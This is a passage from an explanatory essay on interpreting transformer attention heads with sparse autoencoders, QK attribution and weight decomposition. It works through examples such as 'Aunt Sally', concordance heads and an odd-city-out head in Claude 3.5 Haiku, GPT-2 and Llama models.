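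But a simpler explanation is that value vectors at different layers share content. They are computed from the token's residual stream, and much of what the stream holds at layer 4 is probably still there at layer 10. A joint SAE can represent this shared content once, while two separate SAEs have to represent it twice. If all of the content were shared, the joint SAE would need exactly half the combined L0 of the separate SAEs, even if no attention function were split between the layers. The result therefore shows that heads in different layers have similar information to copy, but not that they copy it jointly.

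### Where a trace breaks off

A trace can follow only what the SAEs reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues add a node to the graph for the reconstruction error at each token and layer, so the totals still match the model. These error nodes can feed later features but have no inputs. If half of the water component at "bank" comes from the error node at "river", the trace shows that "river" contributed, but not what it supplied or whether the information came from somewhere earlier.

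These losses compound over several steps. If features account for 90 percent of the influence at each of five steps, only 59 percent of the total runs through features all the way. In one multiple-choice prompt, Kamath and colleagues traced the model's choice back to features that mark the correct answer, but they could not work out how the model had computed those features because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens.

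It therefore helps to report how much of the influence runs through features, but this figure may be higher simply because more features are active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction error but ranked second on the replacement score, one of two measures of how much the graph explains in terms of features. The paper attributes this ranking to JumpReLU's larger budget of 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the TopK designs, because more features provide more paths.

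Pruning removes further detail. Even a short prompt's graph can have millions of connections. The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduce the behavior explained by about a fifth, so a context-driven feature with many small sources could lose most of them.

One can check a trace by switching off the heads it identifies, but later heads may compensate by attending to a token they had previously ignored, which is known as the hydra effect. When Kamath and colleagues altered a feature in the QK circuits of selected heads, they had to include roughly 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads to change its answer. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, fewer than half as many heads were enough. A small effect from switching off one head is therefore weak evidence that the head did not supply the feature.

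Ge and colleagues point out that attribution avoids this problem because it doesn't alter the run. But it can't show whether the feature would have received the same information by another route. It makes sense to repeat the intervention with the other attention patterns fixed and then free to change, because the difference between the results measures the compensation.

Holding attention fixed also hides any effect that one token has on the attention another receives. In the original table for "the river bank", "the" had a value of zero along the water direction, so a trace assigns it no influence on the water feature. But "the" received 9 percent of the attention. If it were removed and the other scores stayed the same, the weight on "river" would rise from 0.67 to 0.73, and the water component at "bank" would rise from 2.0 to 2.2. If an earlier word such as "muddy" raised the score of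 "river" from 2 to 3, the component would rise to about 2.5. The trace would attribute the whole component to "river", unless the head also copied something from "muddy" itself.

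## Explaining why attention chose those tokens

With the attention weights held fixed, a trace can show that the water component at "bank" came from "river", but not why "river" received 67 percent of the attention. Kamath and colleagues explain this using a method they call QK attribution. An attention score is a product of two residual stream vectors. An SAE writes each vector as a sum of features, so multiplying out the two sums shows which pairs of features made the score high. Ge and colleagues had already used this idea on GPT-2 Small, in less depth.

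### Multiplying out the score

Let $i$ be the position that receives information (the query side) and $j$ a position that might supply it (the key side). With $\varepsilon$ for the reconstruction error, the two activations are

$$x_i = b + \sum_q f_q(x_i)\, d_q + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = b + \sum_k f_k(x_j)\, d_k + \varepsilon_j$$

Putting these into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \Big( \sum_{q,k} f_q(x_i)\, f_k(x_j)\; d_q W_{QK} d_k^{\top} + \sum_q f_q(x_i)\, d_q W_{QK} b^{\top} + \sum_k f_k(x_j)\, b\, W_{QK} d_k^{\top} + b\, W_{QK} b^{\top} + E_{ij} \Big)$$

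Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and $E_{ij}$ collects the five products that contain an error. The number $d_q W_{QK} d_k^{\top}$ depends only on the weights of the model and the SAE. It measures how well two features match in this head, and the features' activations scale it.

| Query side | Key side | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| feature | feature | favors or disfavors tokens with the key feature when the current token has the query feature |
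| offset $b$ | feature | favors or disfavors tokens with the key feature, whatever the current token is |
| feature | offset $b$ | none, because it adds the same amount to every token's score |
| offset $b$ | offset $b$ | none, for the same reason |
| an error on either side | anything | can change attention, but no feature explains the change |

The "none" rows hold only approximately in a real model, because layer normalization divides each token's vector by a different number. To apply the formula, one first rescales the features and the offset by the factors from the original run.

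With rotary encoding, the match becomes $(d_q W_Q) \cdot (R_{j-i}\, d_k W_K)$, so the same two features can raise the score at one distance and lower it at another. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotary encoding and say it extends to other kinds of attention.

Errors also matter more here than in ordinary reconstruction, because the attention score depends on two reconstructed vectors. If an SAE rebuilt both in the right direction but at 80 percent of their length, the score would be only 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, of its original value.

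Even with a perfect SAE, the list of terms may be too long to read. With 50 active features at each position, there are 2,500 feature pairs. If each pair contributed 0.002, they would add up to a score of 5, but no single pair would explain much of it.

### The rival token

Suppose a head at "bank" can attend to "river" or to "muddy". Two feature pairs contribute 3 and 1.5 to the score of "river", and "muddy" scores 3. (The numbers are invented, and all other tokens are left out.)

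| Case | Score of "river" | Score of "muddy" | Weight on "river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| both pairs present | 4.5 | 3 | 0.82 |
| without the first pair | 1.5 | 3 | 0.18 |
| without the second pair | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| without both | 0 | 3 | 0.05 |
| both pairs present, weak rival | 4.5 | 0 | 0.99 |
| without the first pair, weak rival | 1.5 | 0 | 0.82 |

The pairs' contributions add up in the score, but their effects on the weight do not. Removing the pairs one at a time lowers the weight by 0.64 and 0.32, which together exceed the original weight. The first pair contributes 3 to the score in every case, but it determines where the head attends when the rival is strong and has little effect when the rival is weak.

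The feature pairs for "river" therefore explain its score, but its weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions, including negative ones, for every position, but they have to look through them by hand to find the competing tokens that matter.

### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". This is induction, and tracing the answer with attention held fixed leads straight back to the first "Sally".

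In the heads that carried the name, QK attribution showed two kinds of matches, one favoring any name and the other favoring the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues tested the second by turning down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the input to the QK circuits of the selected heads. The model then predicted common aunt names instead of repeating "Sally". So these heads needed the features to find "Sally", but the information that an aunt's name should come next must have reached the output by another route.

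The first "Sally" could match in this way only because earlier heads had copied "Aunt" into its vector. The attention scores of those heads came mostly from query features for first names and key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." This is a little surprising, since heads that copy from the previous token usually work by position, and a name could match a title at any distance. The researchers left position out of this analysis. If a text mentioned Aunt Sally and then Aunt Ruth, the match alone could not explain why "Ruth" attends to the nearer "Aunt".

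With a longer name, several pairs of features match at once. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later stops at "Aunt Mary", a "Mary" feature on the query side matches a "token after 'Mary'" feature on the key side, and the aunt-and-uncle features on the two sides match each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with the aunt-and-uncle features, are weak. Kamath et al. call even this account a drastic simplification, because several other kinds of pairs also contribute, including a general preference for names that comes from the query-side offset.

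The method also works for relations other than repetition. Given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", the model answers "grand". Turning down features for "opposite" on the query side made it predict "petit" or near-synonyms such as "faible" instead. Turning down features for adjectives on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

### A marked answer

The next case is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answers B. In the heads that carried "B" to the answer, "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B matched query-side features for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. They also matched the query-side offset, so these heads favor correct answers in any text, but more strongly when the model is about to answer such a question.

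To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned the "correct answer" features down on option B and up on option A or C, again only on the key side, and the model's answer changed. This is good evidence about how the model selects the option, but not about how it recognized 1945 as correct, the step where error nodes had blocked the trace.

### Is a banana yellow?

Kamath and colleagues found that when a model checks "The color of a banana is yellow", two groups of attention heads compare "yellow" with "banana" directly. They call these concordance heads and discordance heads. They had expected the model to first work out what color bananas are and then compare that with "yellow", but found no clear evidence of this.

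| Features on the two sides | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "yellow" and "banana" | higher score | lower score |
| "red" and "banana" | lower score | higher score |

The query comes from the color word and the key from "banana". Concordance heads attend to "banana" when the two fit, and discordance heads attend to it when they clash. The concordance heads then write features for a plausible property into the vector at the color word, while the discordance heads write features for a statement that doesn't fit. So the knowledge that bananas are yellow seems to be in the QK circuits, as a positive or negative match between two features.

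In the "yellow" prompt, the researchers turned one "yellow" feature down and one "red" feature up in the input to these heads' queries. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, so one failed check is enough to reject it.

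The same heads check "18+5=23". At "23", a feature for numbers five apart matches the "5", which raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers those of the discordance heads. If the prompt has a 6 instead of a 5, the effects reverse. Again, there was no clear evidence that the model had computed the sum first.

The interventions show that these heads control the answer. They are weaker evidence that the model never computes the color or the sum, because an SAE can miss a feature and the error terms could contain it. It's also hard to see how a feature for steps of five could check 347 + 168 = 515, so the model may need another mechanism for other sums.

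### The same heads in other texts

All of these explanations come from single prompts, and Kamath and colleagues warn that the heads they name may do other things on other prompts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) looks at what heads do across a large sample of text. Its tool shows the texts where a head attends most strongly and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens in them.

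The simplest of their cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem where one line ends in "dream", the head attends from a later "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Ordinary induction would need an earlier "gleam". Here, a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in ordinary induction, the head promotes the token it reads, in this case a line break. The inexact matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, so an SAE trained on the head's output would probably show a line-break feature and nothing about rhyme. Other heads match words with their translations or opposites, or "aunt" with "uncle".

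A second head has three unrelated jobs. Gurnee and colleagues had studied it as part of character counting, where it attends from one line break to an earlier one. It also joins the two parts of a year, since the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main directions, the three jobs formed separate clusters. Unlike a single neuron, which always writes along the same direction, a head can keep its jobs separate by writing their results to different directions.

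The attributions for years paired a feature for the token "1" with features for three-digit endings, which suggests that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tested this by changing the year in an otherwise fixed prompt and found strong attention only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions were correct for their individual examples but did not reveal this cutoff.

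They also returned to a head that selects the answer in multiple-choice questions. None of its strongest examples were multiple-choice questions. In one text it picked out the content relevant to judging sentiment, and in another it helped to continue a dialogue between two speakers. The features differed each time, but the key side always had one for content the model had marked as relevant, and the query side had one for being about to produce such content. The "correct answer" feature and its counterparts are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together.

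So "attends to the correct answer" correctly described what the head did on the prompt, but it was too narrow to describe the head in general. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general job, though they aren't convinced. They have no description of it precise enough to test on every example, and "relevant content" is vague enough to fit almost anything.

### The odd city out

Another head attends to whatever doesn't belong. In a list of European countries that includes Zambia, it attends from "Europe" to "Zambia". To test this, Luger and colleagues made 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one is foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

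The researchers compared the head's query for each country with its keys for cities, after subtracting the averages. The mean cosine similarity was −0.47 for cities in that country and 0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign. The head lowers the scores of the country's own cities, and the softmax gives the attention to the remaining city, so the head doesn't have to detect foreignness.

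The pattern was much less clean in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places, and others showed attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. The result on the 185 sentences is convincing, but it describes only part of what the head does.

In one puzzling example, from the token "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast", the head gave 87 percent of its attention to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that the strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia and had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian nonprofit. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written the Zambia feature into the vector at "a".

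Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places:

| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

This supports the explanation, since attention almost disappears when the place matches the Zambia feature. But the explanation accounts for only part of the 0.87. The log odds, which measure how far the score of "a" exceeds those of all the other tokens combined, rise from −2.4 for Zambia to −1.0 for the median country and 1.9 for Ivory Coast. Being a country other than Zambia explains about a third of that rise, and something more specific to Ivory Coast must explain the rest.

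The researchers studied one pair of tokens at a time, so they could not detect logic that depends on competition between tokens. For example, a head could give token A a higher score than token B, so that it attends to A when A is present and to B otherwise. The attributions for B alone would look the same whether or not A is present.

### Rules from feature pairs

One can describe a head in general by using its feature pairs to look for rules that should hold in any text. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head and explained its features using those of a public residual-stream SAE. The public SAE has 24,576 features, so there are about 604 million possible query-key feature pairs.

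For each output feature, they took the 100 key features that would raise it most if the head copied them, and the 100 query features that best match each key feature. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their weights or by how much the output feature changed when they slightly adjusted each pair's match. The simplest resulting rule has the form "an earlier 'If' and a current 'then' activate this feature".

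With around 100 such rules, they could predict reasonably well whether most features would be active. Their predictions worsened with layer depth. The test was fairly easy, because it compared a feature's strongest examples with random texts where the feature was off. Random texts contain few near misses, so a rule that is too broad would still look precise.

The more interesting rules describe what must be absent. One first-layer feature fires at the end of web addresses, when "com" follows "://". The table shows the weights behind it:

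| Key feature | Match with "com" | Effect on the output feature when copied |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

If "twitter" appears in the text, it draws attention away from "://" and contributes almost nothing to the feature itself, so the feature stays off. A person reading the feature's strongest examples would see web addresses and miss this exception. Friedman and colleagues found such a distractor for more than a quarter of the features in the first layer, and distractors were more common in higher layers. When they added a distracting word to the start of texts that activated a feature, the activation fell, and each additional copy lowered it further.

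They also found a few counting features. One fires more strongly when "games" appears several times, so no single pair of tokens determines its activation.

The method assumes that the feature that attracts a head's attention is also the one the head copies. This assumption can fail. For example, a head that detects whether the previous word was an adjective would use position to find the word but copy information about its meaning. The rules also consider only one pair of features at a time, while an attention score may combine a positive contribution from a pair representing the words with a negative contribution from a pair representing their distance. Some of the rules extracted from GPT-2 do contain position features. In a model with rotary position embeddings, however, part of the effect of distance arises inside the head, where no feature represents it.

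### Scores from the weights alone

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) use no text to find features that affect attention. For every head in the next layer, they compute how well each pair of SAE features matches. They then apply a softmax over all the key features, as though each were a token competing for attention.

A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, more than 95 percent of this simulated attention goes to ten key features. It is a "key hub" if it receives, on average, more than 25 percent of the attention from its ten strongest query features.

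| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0.9% |

I would not read these percentages as the share of features with a special role in attention.

The simulation applies layer normalization to one feature at a time, which scales the feature up as if it were the whole activation. The larger scores make the softmax more concentrated, so more features pass the 95 percent mark. Liu and Deng show that leaving out the normalization hardly changes the order of the features, but the threshold also depends on the size of the scores. The simulation also makes each feature compete with the whole dictionary, while a real text activates only a small part of it, and this reduces the number of features that pass.

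Their ablations are better evidence. They removed query specialists from real prompts and compared the effect with that of removing other features of similar size at the same token. Removing the specialists typically changed the head's attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much, depending on the model and layer. For key hubs, the ratio was 9 to 37. The weights therefore do pick out features that steer attention, but the absolute effect of a hub was small. Removing one typically changed the average attention from later tokens by 0.003 or less.

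Because the method covers only the layer directly after the SAE, it misses features that heads in later layers use. It also leaves out the rotary rotation, so it can't show at what distance two features match.

### Contrasting queries and keys

An SAE may divide one relation between tokens among many features. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid this by working directly with a head's queries and keys. One first chooses a property, such as belonging to the category that the prompt asks about. For each query $q$, one takes a key $k^{+}$ from a token with the property and a key $k^{-}$ from a token without it, and computes

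$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{+}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q^{\top} k^{-}\big]$$

With queries and keys as rows, each product is a matrix with one entry for each pair of query and key dimensions. If the two sets of keys differ only in the property, the subtraction cancels everything else. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$ then gives the directions that represent the property in the queries and in the keys, and the number of large singular values shows how many directions represent it.

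In a small trained head with two known properties, the method recovered the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. When the head had too few, the properties shared directions and the method recovered the wrong number.

Lee et al. then studied heads in Llama 3.1 8B that find the items of a requested category in a list, such as the fruits. Each of five categories needed only one direction. The setup nearly guarantees this, because the prompts for one category all ask for the same thing. If the query barely varies, $\Delta C$ is roughly that query multiplied by the difference between the average keys, and such a matrix has only one direction. The intervention is more informative. Exchanging the parts of two keys that lie in the five category directions moved much of the attention from one item to the other, while exchanging the parts in five random directions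 moved much less.

The second task gives the model a list of objects in boxes and asks which box holds a particular object, such as the jam. Some heads find the box using both the object's position in the list and its identity. Representing position took two or three directions, and representing identity took nine or ten. Swapping either the position or the identity part of the keys moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

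Because the score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could divide it into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. In their example, the remainder was visible on many tokens. The method usefully shows how much it leaves unexplained, but the division isn't unique, since any overlap between the parts goes to whichever one they remove first. The main drawback is that someone has to think of the property beforehand, and nobody would have thought to test for Zambia at the word "a".

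### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues need neither SAE features nor a list of properties, because they split the query and key matrices into simple pieces. Each piece reads the residual stream along one direction and writes along another. If query piece $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes $u_c$, and key piece $c'$ reads along $v'_{c'}$ and writes $u'_{c'}$, the score is proportional to

$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (x_i \cdot v_c)\; \big(u_c \cdot R_{j-i}\, u'_{c'}\big)\; (v'_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

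The first and last factors measure how strongly the two tokens activate the pieces. The middle factor measures how well the pieces match at the distance between the tokens, so rotary encoding is built into the explanation. The method uses the full activations, so there is no SAE error, and a leftover piece accounts for any difference between the other pieces and the original weights. The second layer of their model uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, or only 720 pairs.

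The query piece that makes heads attend to recent tokens does so by matching a key piece that is active on nearly every token. This match is strongest at short distances. The query piece also matches a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which is active on about 16 percent of tokens. That match is strongest further back, so it makes heads attend to earlier boundaries in the text. Different heads cover different ranges of distance.

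A third behavior depends more on content. A query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" matches one key piece for "it" and another that responds mostly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", mainly in two heads. The detector is crude, since a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

The method's ability to expose such mistakes is an advantage, since a label based on the strongest examples would probably have been "it is". But the model is very small, and most of the attention scores in this layer involve at least one piece that is active nearly all the time. For those scores, the pieces explain the effect of distance well but explain little about the meaning of the tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues also have not yet followed these pieces from one attention layer to the next, which would be necessary to explain a case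 like the Zambia feature at "a".
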